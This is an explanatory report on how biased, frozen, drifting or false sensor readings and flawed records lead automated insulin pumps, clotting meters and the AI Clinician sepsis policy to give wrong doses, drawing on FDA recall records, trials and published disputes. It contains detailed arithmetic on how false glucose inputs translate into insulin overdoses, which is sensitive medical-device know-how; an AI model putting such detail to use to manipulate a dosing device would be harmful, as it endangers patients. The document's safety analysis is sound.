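The correction factor can increase or reduce the harm from a false reading. NHS Forth Valley's sheet recommends stronger corrections to keep people in range longer, with a factor below 1,580 divided by the day's total insulin, or below 39.5 for someone who uses 40 units a day. If one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, correcting a false excess of 180 mg/dL with a factor of 39.5 would lower it by about 228 mg/dL before the 60% limit applies. A strong setting may well be right when the sensor is accurate, but it increases the effect of sensor errors.

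Manufacturers also change limits to suit people who need more insulin. Control-IQ used to limit the wearer's programmed background rate to 3 units an hour while automation was on. The FDA (2023) cleared a version that allows the full programmed rate, up to 15 units an hour. That makes sense for someone with a high requirement, but the old limit had the advantage of applying even when the sensor was wrong.

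Other pumps divide insulin differently between background delivery and correction doses. According to a July product comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, one pump can give correction doses as often as every five minutes once glucose passes 120. Another gives no automatic correction doses but can raise background insulin to 400% of its usual rate. The figures calculated here for Control-IQ therefore don't apply to these pumps, although the effect of a lasting bias does.

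### Why the shape of the error matters

Two errors of the same size can have very different effects, depending on how they change over time.

| Error | What the sensor reports | What happens to true glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Always 50 too high | Falls to 50 below target and stays there |
| Brief spike | 300 once, then correct readings | Barely changes, unless the spike triggers a large dose |
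| Frozen value | 200, whatever the true glucose | Keeps falling for as long as the pump gives extra insulin |
| Drift | Correct at first, then 5 higher every hour | Falls by about 5 an hour while the reading stays on target |
| False trend | A rise that isn't happening | Falls after a dose for a high that never arrives |

The effect of a constant bias is limited because the reading still falls when true glucose falls. Errors proportional to glucose are slightly less dangerous because they shrink as glucose falls. A sensor that reads 50% too high is off by 60 when true glucose is 120, but by 37 when true glucose is 73 and the sensor shows 110.

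A frozen value has no such limit. If the sensor is stuck at 200 mg/dL, no amount of insulin brings the reading down, so the controller loses the feedback that would normally make it stop. Every hour that the pump gives one unit more than the person needs, it adds insulin that will eventually lower their glucose by another 50 mg/dL. A sensor that stopped transmitting would be safer. After 20 minutes without data, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the wearer's programmed background insulin, according to the FDA's summary. A frozen sensor that keeps transmitting wouldn't trigger that safeguard.

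Whether a brief spike matters depends mostly on timing. If a pump responds to one false reading by tripling a background rate of 1 unit an hour for five minutes, it delivers an extra 0.17 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by about 8 mg/dL. If the same spike triggers one of Control-IQ's hourly corrections, the wearer gets up to 2.28 units.

The spike could also end up in a meal dose. Control-IQ copies the current sensor reading into its dose calculator, which ignores whether glucose is rising or falling. The manufacturer looked at doses that people in the product's main trial requested when the sensor read above 250. The sensor recorded at least five values below 70 in the five hours after 13% of the 2,252 doses based on the copied reading, and after 9% of the 384 doses where the person had changed the glucose value or the dose. This doesn't prove that the changes prevented low glucose,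 because people chose when to make them, and some may have known that their glucose was already falling. The manufacturer responded by adding instructions to the user guide and training materials.

Drift is hard to notice because the readings don't change suddenly. After ten hours of drift at 5 mg/dL an hour, the wearer's glucose is at 60 mg/dL, but the screen shows an almost flat line at 110. Many people would take that line as proof that the pump was working unusually well.

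False trends matter most to controllers that forecast. Suppose true glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reports 120 and then 135 five minutes later, an apparent rise of 3 mg/dL per minute. A straight line drawn 30 minutes ahead reaches 225, so an error of 15 in the reading becomes an error of 105 in the forecast. At 225, Control-IQ's formula gives a correction dose of 1.38 units. Good software reduces the problem by using more readings. If the same false rise took 15 minutes, the line would reach only 165, and the formula would give no correction dose.

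### False highs and false lows

The bias formula gives errors in both directions equal weight, but a reading that is too high is more dangerous in the short term. If the target is 110, a sensor that reads 50 too high leaves the wearer at 60, while one that reads 50 too low leaves them at 160. A night at 160 does little damage, though years of high glucose harm the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

A large false low is more serious. If the sensor is stuck at 60, the pump stops giving insulin. Most pump users have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so they soon run short. Without insulin, the body can't use sugar properly and breaks down fat instead, which produces acids called ketones. A buildup of ketones causes diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. Ketoacidosis normally takes several hours to develop, whereas an overdose of rapid-acting insulin can make someone's blood sugar dangerously low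 within an hour or two.

The FDA's summary of the current version, in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), warns that people whose sensors read high because of hydroxyurea could miss low-glucose alerts as well as get too much insulin. A false low, by contrast, sets off the alarm, which gives the wearer a reason to check with a fingertip blood test. But if they trust the alarm and eat sugar, their glucose rises further while the pump is withholding insulin.

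Control-IQ's six-month main trial randomly assigned 112 people to the automated pump and 56 to a pump without automated dosing. Two software faults interrupted the trial and accidentally provided some evidence on the effects of too much and too little insulin. The first caused several deliveries of excess insulin, and nobody reported an injury. The second wrongly stopped insulin in about 45 people, one of whom developed raised ketones (2.1 mmol/L) but not ketoacidosis. The trial's one case of ketoacidosis came from a failure of the infusion set, the tubing and needle that carry insulin into the body.

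The wrong doses in this trial came from software faults rather than false readings, but an insulin dose affects the body the same way whatever caused the error. Most of the wrong doses did no lasting harm. That result may not hold for other patients, because the participants had training, were mostly well educated, and had ketone meters at home. The FDA also considered the trial too small to measure rates of rare events such as severe low glucose and ordered a follow-up study of at least 1,354 people.

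### How the harm outlasts the error

If the sensor recovers after two hours for the person whose forecast stayed at 300, just after the third correction dose, about 1.45 units will have acted and true glucose will have fallen from 120 to roughly 47 mg/dL. The pump will then get the right reading and stop all insulin, but 3.1 units of the corrections won't have acted yet, enough to lower glucose by another 155 mg/dL.

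The pump can compensate only by withholding the background insulin the person would otherwise have received. If that is 1 unit an hour, making up for 3.1 units takes about three hours, and the person needs sugar long before then. A correct reading at this point helps mainly by finally setting off the alarm.

Some errors can also persist in the pump's settings. The 400% limit in ADCES's comparison applies to an "adaptive basal rate," a background rate that the software calculates from recent insulin use. Adapting the rate is useful because people's insulin needs change with growth, illness and exercise. But the software can't easily distinguish insulin the person needed from insulin delivered because of a false reading.

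Suppose someone normally needs 40 units of insulin a day. For three days a sensor reads too high, the pump gives extra insulin, and the person keeps snacking to avoid going low. The record shows 52 units a day, and because of the snacks, glucose doesn't look especially low. If the software gives the latest three days half the weight in its estimate, it now works from 46 units a day, which is 15% too many. When the person puts in a new, accurate sensor, the pump still starts from a background rate that is too high, and a limit based on that rate is too high as well.

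Feedback from the new sensor would correct much of this. If the person's actual use went straight back to 40 units, the estimate would drop to 43 after another three days, then 41.5, then 40.75. This kind of error therefore takes more than a week to fade, and the pump is more likely to cause a low during that time. The risk is greatest if the next sensor also reads high, because the pump then adds the new error to what is left of the old one.

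### Looking for false inputs before a device is sold

Engineers can study these effects safely by connecting a controller to a simulated patient and falsifying the readings that pass between them. They first need to know which false readings are plausible, which is hard to determine when a dosing system has parts from several companies. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 medical devices that use machine learning and found 11 susceptible to false input through connected equipment. The review analyzed designs and known weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often attempts to harm a patient would succeed.

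Deliberate attacks are only part of the problem. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse event reports in which more than 80% of events with machine-learning devices involved problems acquiring data. That figure includes missing data as well as false data, and it covers many devices that don't dose anything. Mitra and colleagues also note that the automated insulin pumps on the market in 2025 did not use machine learning, so the figure is not a failure rate for pumps.

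Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, present a tool that helps manufacturers look for such problems during design, using a description of the device and a map of its connections. In one example, a meter sends glucose readings to a phone, which passes them to a program on a remote server. The program calculates the insulin dose and sends it back to the phone and a pump. If a reading becomes false anywhere before the calculation, the program gets the wrong input even when the program itself is secure. Patients often put these parts together themselves, and few know much about security.

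The SAMD tool identifies the technologies in each part of a device, searches a public database for their known weaknesses, and uses a language model to describe how false data could reach the dose calculation or diagnosis. The researchers tried it on five FDA-cleared devices. One, d-Nav, calculates insulin doses. The other four estimate bone density, screen for diabetic eye disease, assess embryos and monitor vital signs.

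All the technologies the tool picked out were in the devices' documents. Of the weaknesses it retrieved, 63.2% were relevant, so an analyst would have to discard more than a third. The scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, and the slowest took a little over three minutes. However, a language model did the scoring, so the 95.3% is weaker evidence than a test on real equipment would be. The figures for technologies and weaknesses measure only whether the tool's findings were correct, not how many real problems it missed.

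A manufacturer could still use this to quickly list things to check. It doesn't estimate how large a false reading would be, how long it would last or how the patient's glucose would change, which determine whether the patient is harmed.

### When a false reading does little harm

A lasting bias causes injury only when it exceeds the gap between the target and the level at which harm begins. For a pump with a target of 110, a bias of more than 40 takes the wearer below 70, and one of more than 56 takes them below 54, which doctors treat as serious. Raising the target to 150 increases those margins to 80 and 96.

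The extra margin from a higher glucose target comes with less time in the desired range. In a small early study of Omnipod 5, adolescents and adults spent 72.5% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL with a target of 110 mg/dL, compared with 63.7% with a target of 150. Children spent 71.2% of the time in that range with the lower target and 53.5% with the higher one. Only 11 or 12 people in each age group used the lower target, so the exact differences are uncertain. Most wearers would understandably choose 110, since their glucose control affects them every day and they may never have a badly biased sensor.

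A wide therapeutic index also adds a margin of safety, but slow drug action may not. Suppose a laboratory's INR results are always 1.0 too low and a program adjusts warfarin to reach a reading of 2.5. The patient's true INR still ends up at 3.5, above the usual range of 2 to 3, though it takes longer than it would with a fast-acting drug. The delay protects the patient only if someone runs a different test or notices unusual bruising in that time.

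A cap on the dose can also prevent the harm if it is low enough for the particular patient. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a research insulin system that allows at most 2 units as a correction. For someone whose glucose falls by 20 per unit, two unneeded units lower it from 120 to 80, which is safe. For the person in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by 50 per unit, the same cap allows a drop from 120 to 20. A cap of 1 unit would keep that person at 70, but it would also slow treatment when a reading of 300 is correct.

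## Recorded failures in devices that measure and dose

Recall records show that several of these errors have reached patients. In the United States, a recall can be a software update or a letter warning users, as well as a return of the device. The FDA sorts recalls by how badly the fault could hurt someone. Class I, the most serious, covers faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. Class II covers faults whose harm would probably be temporary or treatable, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

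### Correct readings that pump software altered

In February 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care began a Class I recall of new software for two insulin pumps, the t:slim X2 and the Mobi. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), version 7.9 would "incorrectly interpolate glucose trends" when the pump lost its connection to the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The wearer could then get too much or too little insulin.

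Interpolation fills a gap in data with estimates based on the values on either side. Suppose the sensor reports 270 mg/dL, the connection drops for 20 minutes, and the next reading is 240. A straight line between them shows a gentle fall, with 262.5, 255 and 247.5 for the missing readings. The pump forecasts from the trend, so wrong estimates in the gap can change the dose even though both sensor readings were right.

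The FDA's record contains no further explanation of the error, but 255 is the largest whole number that fits in one byte of computer memory. A program that tries to store a larger number in a byte can start again from zero, so that 270 becomes 14. This is only a guess at the mechanism, but if it happened here, the software would have filled the gap with 70.5, 127 and 183.5. Glucose that was really falling by 1.5 mg/dL per minute would have seemed to rise by about 11 mg/dL per minute, which could have led the pump to add insulin.

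The FDA lists the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change." The recall covered 63 t:slim X2 pumps and, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), 85 Mobi pumps. The numbers are probably small because few people had Control-IQ+, the dosing program involved. Tandem didn't announce its general US launch until March, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*. The company phoned the affected customers on February 28 and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off. Their pumps could still deliver insulin at programmed rates but couldn't adjust it automatically.

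A second Tandem recall began that August and involved many more pumps. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025), a copy of the FDA's entry, describes a defect in pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 glucose sensor. The defect could cause "an unexpected automatic insulin correction bolus," an extra dose that could push glucose too low. Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system* presents automatic corrections partly as a way to cover meals the wearer forgot to dose for. An unneeded correction therefore gives extra insulin to someone who may not have eaten.

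RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists a quantity of 122,958, about 830 times as many as in the February recall, yet the FDA placed this defect in Class II. The defect would count as contaminated data if the pump received a false reading or altered a correct one, but not if it only miscalculated the dose. The public entry doesn't specify which of these happened.

### Sensors that read too low

Abbott has recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors both for reading too high and for reading too low. In July 2024, it recalled three lots because some sensors could give falsely high readings, which can lead to an insulin overdose. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths.

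The recall of November 2025 was far larger and concerned falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines for the Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that about half of them had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated with this issue." Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

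The FDA dated the first count to November 14. By January 7, 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA shares update about CGM sensor recalls* reports that the FDA handled the problem as four recalls, all Class I.

Over an hour or two, a false high is more dangerous than a false low, but people wear these sensors for about two weeks, long enough for a lasting error to do harm. This may explain the seven deaths reported with false lows, which the FDA warns about when they occur "over an extended period." The 2025 recall also covered many more sensors than the three lots recalled in 2024, so comparing the two injury counts doesn't show which kind of error is worse.

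The FDA describes the harm as coming through people's own decisions. Someone who believes a false low glucose reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. But some pumps also take their readings from the Libre 3 Plus, and a false low can cause them to reduce or stop insulin without the wearer deciding anything. The recall instructions explain what users of connected insulin devices should do.

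Neither Abbott nor the FDA gives a separate count for people with linked pumps, so we don't know how many of them were harmed by false low readings, though we know how such readings would harm them. The seven deaths are good evidence that a widely used sensor can fail on a large scale, but weak evidence about how often these failures cause injuries through automated pumps. Accuracy rules for glucose sensors don't remove this risk, because a production line can still make defective sensors from a design that passed its tests.

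### Late readings, leaks and false blockages

When a closed-loop device detects a fault, it enters a fallback mode, which is supposed to be the safe choice. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a problem with this mode that Beta Bionics had to correct in March 2026. After a delayed reading from a Dexcom G7 sensor, iLet pumps running software versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 could switch to their fallback mode and dose without sensor data.

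In that mode the pump gave only background insulin and the meal doses that the wearer requested. It didn't correct high glucose or cut insulin when glucose was low unless the wearer entered a blood test result. This could continue until the sensor expired or the wearer replaced it, and a G7 sensor lasts at least ten days. The FDA warned of severely high and severely low glucose.

The recall covered 1,080 pumps. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software change control," meaning how a company manages changes to its programs. Users could fix the problem by installing version 1.4.4 through a phone app.

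Ignoring an old reading is sensible, because a pump that treats it as current is using contaminated data. But the iLet's switch could last for days after a short delay had ended, and it removed the feedback that normally stops insulin when glucose falls.

Dosing software also relies on a record of how much insulin the pump has delivered, and that record can be wrong even when the glucose reading is correct. In another recall from March 2026, some Omnipod 5 pumps had a tear in an internal tube, so insulin leaked into the device instead of reaching the wearer. The software would still count the leaked insulin as a delivered dose. If glucose stays high despite repeated doses, the pump may reach its limit on automated insulin and alert the wearer to check their blood glucose, according to Beudamed, which copies the FDA's recall reasons. The limit is meant to prevent overdoses but can also reveal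 a leak, though not every faulty pump raised an alarm.

Gravity can also make an insulin pump's record of doses wrong. In February 2026, Medtronic recalled several series of MiniMed pumps because they could deliver too much insulin when the pump was above the place where insulin enters the body, and too little when it was below.

Most recorded faults in these pumps have little to do with sensor data. Beudamed lists 12 separate recalls for this class of pump from February 2025 to March 2026, and only three clearly concern the handling of glucose readings. Others involve broken speakers, a faulty lock screen, and a Czech user guide that told people to check that the tubing was connected to their body when it should have been disconnected.

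The largest injury count comes from a later recall. On November 25, 2026, the FDA announced that some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps could detect a blockage in the flow of insulin when there was none. After such an alarm, the pump suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery (Newsroom America, *FDA*, 2026). Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28 (Ticong, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*, 2026).

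This false signal is about the pump's tubing, not the patient, so it falls just outside the definition of contaminated data. The result is similar, because the device changes treatment based on false information without anyone's approval. Stopping is the right response to a real blockage, but a pump that stops whenever it detects a problem isn't always safe, because someone who sleeps through the alarm goes without insulin.

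### A faulty clotting meter and a major drug trial

Alere's INRatio was a handheld meter that estimated a warfarin patient's INR from a drop of blood. Patients and clinicians used its results to decide on the next dose, and the meter itself delivered no drug. The case shows that a biased measurement can lead to the wrong dose even when a person makes every decision.

In May 2014, Alere recalled one type of test strip used by professionals after receiving nine reports of serious adverse events, three of which described bleeding associated with patient deaths (Alere, 2014). The strips had shown an INR in or near the target range when a laboratory found a much higher one. According to The Hospitalist, the errors in these reports ranged from 3.1 to 12.2 INR units. If a strip showed an apparently safe 2.5, the true INR would have been at least 5.6, which carries a high risk of bleeding.

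In December, Alere extended its warning to the whole system. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall INRatio 2 Monitors* (2015) covers 231,967 test systems and lists the cause as "Under Investigation by firm." Results could be too low if the patient had certain medical conditions or the user didn't follow the instructions. Clinicians were to stop using the meter for anyone whose hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, was outside 30% to 55%. Anemia lowers the hematocrit, so an anemic patient could get repeated falsely low results, and retesting on the same meter wouldn't necessarily reveal the error.

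Alere gave up on the product in July 2016. According to FDA's *Alere Recalls INRatio® and INRatio2® PT/INR Monitoring System* (2016), the company couldn't develop a modification that made the system safe and effective. The company still asked patients to keep using their meters until they had switched to another method, presumably because taking warfarin without testing is also dangerous. POGO's *Faulty Blood Testing Devices to Be Withdrawn from Market* describes an FDA workshop in March 2016 at which participants made clear that other companies' clotting tests had problems too.

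By then, the meter had guided treatment in ROCKET AF, a trial comparing warfarin with a newer blood thinner, rivaroxaban. Patel, Mahaffey and colleagues published the results in *Rivaroxaban versus Warfarin in Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation* (2011). They randomly assigned 14,264 people with an irregular heartbeat to the two drugs, about half to each. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

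To conceal which drug each patient was taking, the meter displayed a code instead of an INR. An independent monitor decoded it and sent the clinic the real INR for patients on warfarin and an invented one for patients on rivaroxaban. Doctors used these values to adjust the tablets. If the meter read too low, a doctor would raise the warfarin dose of a patient who was already taking enough, and the normal procedure provided no second measurement to check the reading against.

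The error could also have made rivaroxaban look safer than it was, because too much warfarin causes extra bleeding. Bleeding inside the skull occurred at a rate of 0.5% a year with rivaroxaban and 0.7% with warfarin, and this difference was one of the main arguments for the new drug. The trial judged how well doctors controlled warfarin by the share of time that patients spent in the target INR range, but those readings came from the same meter and so couldn't show whether patients had received too much.

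In the BMJ article *Rivaroxaban: can we trust the evidence?* (2016), Deborah Cohen questioned the trial's results. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA each examined the problem that year and kept their favorable view of rivaroxaban. The FDA concluded that the meter's effect on strokes and bleeding had been minimal. That conclusion is reassuring about the trial as a whole, but it leaves open whether particular patients bled because a false reading had raised their dose.

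About 7,100 people took warfarin in the trial, and their clinics all used the same type of meter. Doctors usually make different mistakes with different patients, but a flaw in a shared meter pushes many doses in the same direction. So does a flaw in a pump's software, which may run on 100,000 devices.

### What the counts can and cannot show

Dividing the number of injuries by the number of devices doesn't give the true risk. For the Libre 3, the 736 events can't be divided by the 3 million sensors, because the events are worldwide and the sensors are only those in the United States. The American figures are 57 reports for roughly 1.5 million used or expired sensors, or about one per 26,000. But some of those sensors expired in their boxes, many of the others probably worked properly, and the 57 reports may include coincidences and leave out real injuries.

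Coincidences are likely because people with diabetes have emergencies even when their equipment works. The 1.5 million sensors would provide about 57,500 years of use if each were worn for 14 days. If one wearer in a hundred developed ketoacidosis each year, about 575 would develop it while wearing one of these sensors, even if every sensor worked perfectly. The real number would be lower, since many wearers have type 2 diabetes, in which ketoacidosis is less common, but it could easily exceed the 57 reports. Manufacturers must report an event when their device may have caused or contributed to it, even without proof that it did.

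The same calculation shows that real harm could easily go unnoticed, because a hundred extra cases of ketoacidosis would be hard to see among several hundred ordinary ones. A case is counted only if someone suspects the device and tells the company, and by then the wearer may have thrown the sensor away.

Deaths from too much insulin are especially easy to miss. Cells keep using glucose after the heart stops, so low glucose in a blood sample taken after death doesn't prove that it was low before. Ketoacidosis, which can result from too little insulin, leaves clearer traces, such as high ketone levels. Reports of deaths may therefore overrepresent cases of too little insulin, although an overdose causes harm faster.

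Publicity also affects how many injuries are reported. Reported Libre 3 injuries rose by 124 between November 14 and January 7, a period when Abbott wrote to its customers and news outlets covered the recall. Some people may only then have connected an earlier emergency with their sensor, so the increase doesn't show that injuries were becoming more frequent.

The totals also depend on what companies count. Healthcare Packaging's *Alere recalls INRatio and INRatio2 PT/INR Monitor System* gives 18,924 malfunction reports, only 14 of which involved serious injuries. The FDA's definition of a serious injury includes one that needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage, so the Mobi's 1,248 injuries could range from a few hours of hospital treatment to a life-threatening illness.

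Recall records are much better evidence that a fault exists and of how many devices might share it. None of the notices described here attributes a death to an automated pump that acted on a false glucose reading. This is only slightly reassuring, because the reporting system would be poor at detecting such a death.

### The case from benefit

Defenders of automated insulin delivery can reply that a list of recalls leaves out the harm that the devices prevent. People who dose by hand miscount carbohydrates, forget doses and sleep through low glucose, and these mistakes don't appear in recall records. A fair comparison would include all the harm with automation and all the harm without it.

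In trials, Control-IQ automated insulin delivery has had good results on average. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the main Control-IQ trial. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva and colleagues, 2025) reports a 13-week trial of Control-IQ+ in adults. The comparison group in that trial kept its usual way of taking insulin and also received glucose sensors.

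*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people* (Karges and colleagues, 2025) compared automated pumps with ordinary pumps and sensors in the routine care of patients aged 2 to 20, most of them in Germany and Austria. In the table, a severe low is one that requires another person's help.

| Study | People | Time in range: automated vs. comparison | Severe lows: automated vs. comparison |
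|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 | 71% vs. 59% | None vs. none |
| Kudva and colleagues | 319 | 64% vs. 52% | 1 person vs. none |
| Karges and colleagues | 13,922 | 64% vs. 52% | 5.6 vs. 6.6 per 100 person-years |

A difference of 12 percentage points is almost three more hours in range every day. In the two randomized trials, the differences were 11 and 14 points after the researchers adjusted for how the groups differed at the start. Over many years, that extra time in range should reduce the lasting damage from high glucose.

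The evidence on severe lows is less clear. Brown and colleagues recorded none, but they followed the 112 people with automated pumps for only 56 person-years in total. With no events in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 56, or about 5 per 100 person-years, by a standard statistical rule. That is close to the rate Karges and colleagues found in everyday use, so we can conclude little from the absence of events in the trial.

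The much larger cohort gives a better estimate. For every 1,000 young people followed for a year, those using automated pumps had about 10 fewer severe lows than those without them, though chance could explain that difference. They also had about 3 fewer comas from low glucose, a statistically significant difference, but about 8 more cases of ketoacidosis (1.74 per 100 person-years, compared with 0.96). Families and doctors chose the treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the higher rate of ketoacidosis fits the recall records, in which several faults also left people with too little insulin.

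On this evidence, most people who can use an automated pump are probably better off with one, even allowing for the recalls. But an average benefit does little to excuse a particular defect. Once Beta Bionics released version 1.4.4, iLet users could get rid of that fault and keep the benefits of automated dosing.

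## Dosing policies learned from flawed patient records

A program can learn a wrong dose from old patient records even when its code is correct. This makes the error harder to find than a faulty line of code, which a software update can remove once engineers find it. Unlike a bad sensor, the error also affects every patient the program classifies as being in the same condition.

The best-known example of such a policy is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat sepsis partly with fluid through a drip and partly with vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels and raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician is decision support and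 doesn't control a pump, but a closed-loop system could learn its doses in the same way and would have the same problems.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The developers started with the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients at a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of the records to learn dosing policies and the rest to choose the best one.

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and drugs received.
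2. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar values, called states.
3. They divided fluid and vasopressor into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted which states the patients moved to next.
5. They gave a score of +100 to each patient who survived for 90 days and −100 to each who died, then had the software find the combination in each state with the best expected score.

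The software works backward from the outcomes:

value of a dose = average, over the states that followed it, of (reward + 0.99 × value of that state)

The reward is zero until the patient's record ends in survival or death. If 80 of 100 patients survive after a certain dose, the value of that dose is roughly 80 − 20 = 60. The developers left out any move between states that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy couldn't rely on a treatment that had worked once by luck.

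In a later test on records from 128 other hospitals, the policy's estimated score was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

### How record errors enter the policy

Averaging can produce a false value from correct measurements. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for an hour, a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 80 for the next three hours. The average for the four-hour block is 72.5, above the usual target of 65. The record then shows a patient with adequate pressure who received a vasopressor, and if the patient survives, the policy may learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Jeter, Josef and colleagues raised this objection to the four-hour blocks in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*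 (2019).

Filling gaps in the records can have a similar effect. The AI Clinician's developers carried the last measurement forward for a limited time, then used data from similar patients to estimate whatever was still missing. Suppose a patient's lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, is mildly raised at 6 a.m. and nobody measures it again until noon. If the patient gets much worse at 9 a.m. and the doctor responds with a large dose, the filled-in record pairs that dose with the mildly raised 6 a.m. result.

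Blocks also hide the order of events, so the effect of a drug can look like the reason for giving it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids this by pairing the measurements in each block with the treatment in the next one. Hospitals date laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could also use results that the doctors hadn't seen yet. When its developers moved the slower tests four hours later in the outside hospitals' records, the policy's estimated score barely changed, so this error probably mattered little.

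Treatments can also go missing from the data. In the outside hospitals' database, the developers found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. If the software misses a label, a treated patient appears untreated. The developers reasonably excluded every hospital whose data they doubted, but Jeter and colleagues calculated that only 2.3% of the database made it into the final analysis.

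The hardest problem can occur even when every entry is accurate, because doctors give more drug to sicker patients, who die more often. The table shows an invented example in which a vasopressor lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

| Patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 6 of 10 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
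| Both groups together | 24 of 100 (24%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

If the same state contains both groups, the software has only the figures in the bottom row, where the drug seems to nearly double the risk of death. More records won't help unless they show how ill each patient was.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, saw this happen with a sepsis policy they trained. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software favored minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were coauthors, so they knew about the problem. The AI Clinician's rule against treatments that doctors rarely gave provides some protection from it.

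### The dispute over the scores

Nobody had treated a patient according to the AI Clinician's policy, so its score of 84.5 was an estimate from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. The method, called importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have recommended:

patient's weight = product, over all blocks, of (chance that the policy gives the recorded dose ÷ chance that doctors give it)

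Few patients end up with much weight in the estimate. If a policy matches the doctors' choice 60% of the time and a stay lasts 13 blocks, only about one patient in 770 matches throughout. Developers soften the calculation so that a single mismatch doesn't remove a patient, but the estimate can still depend on a small and unusual group.

Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in most of the 500 versions the developers built for the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the scoring counted deaths against the doctors but largely ignored those deaths when a policy would have acted differently from the doctors.

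Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug policy's score reflects only the patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score couldn't have the same cause because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. The first point explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people.

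The critics also built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients, using one-hour blocks. They showed one example in which it recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for hours. The developers objected that this was a different model with a much narrower group of patients, and that one chosen example proves little. They were right, and the example is weak evidence against the AI Clinician itself.

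On other points the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. The developers agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" and said they chose it partly because of the available data. They also accepted that the first model might have learned some wrong decisions, and said it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. They defended its safety by reporting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had made the choice it recommended. That is a low threshold, and the model's recommendations in the other 237 states didn't meet it.

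Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patient data into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The treatments recommended in the later runs matched those from the first run only 26% of the time. When an arbitrary choice changes most of the recommendations, it is very hard to tell how many come from errors in the records.

### Testing the AI Clinician against four hazards

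In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured how often the policy recommended something plainly dangerous, without trying to determine which treatment was best. They defined four hazards with the help of expert clinicians and looked for them at 984,269 points in the Boston records. The team included several of the AI Clinician's developers.

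| Hazard | Times it could have occurred | How often clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

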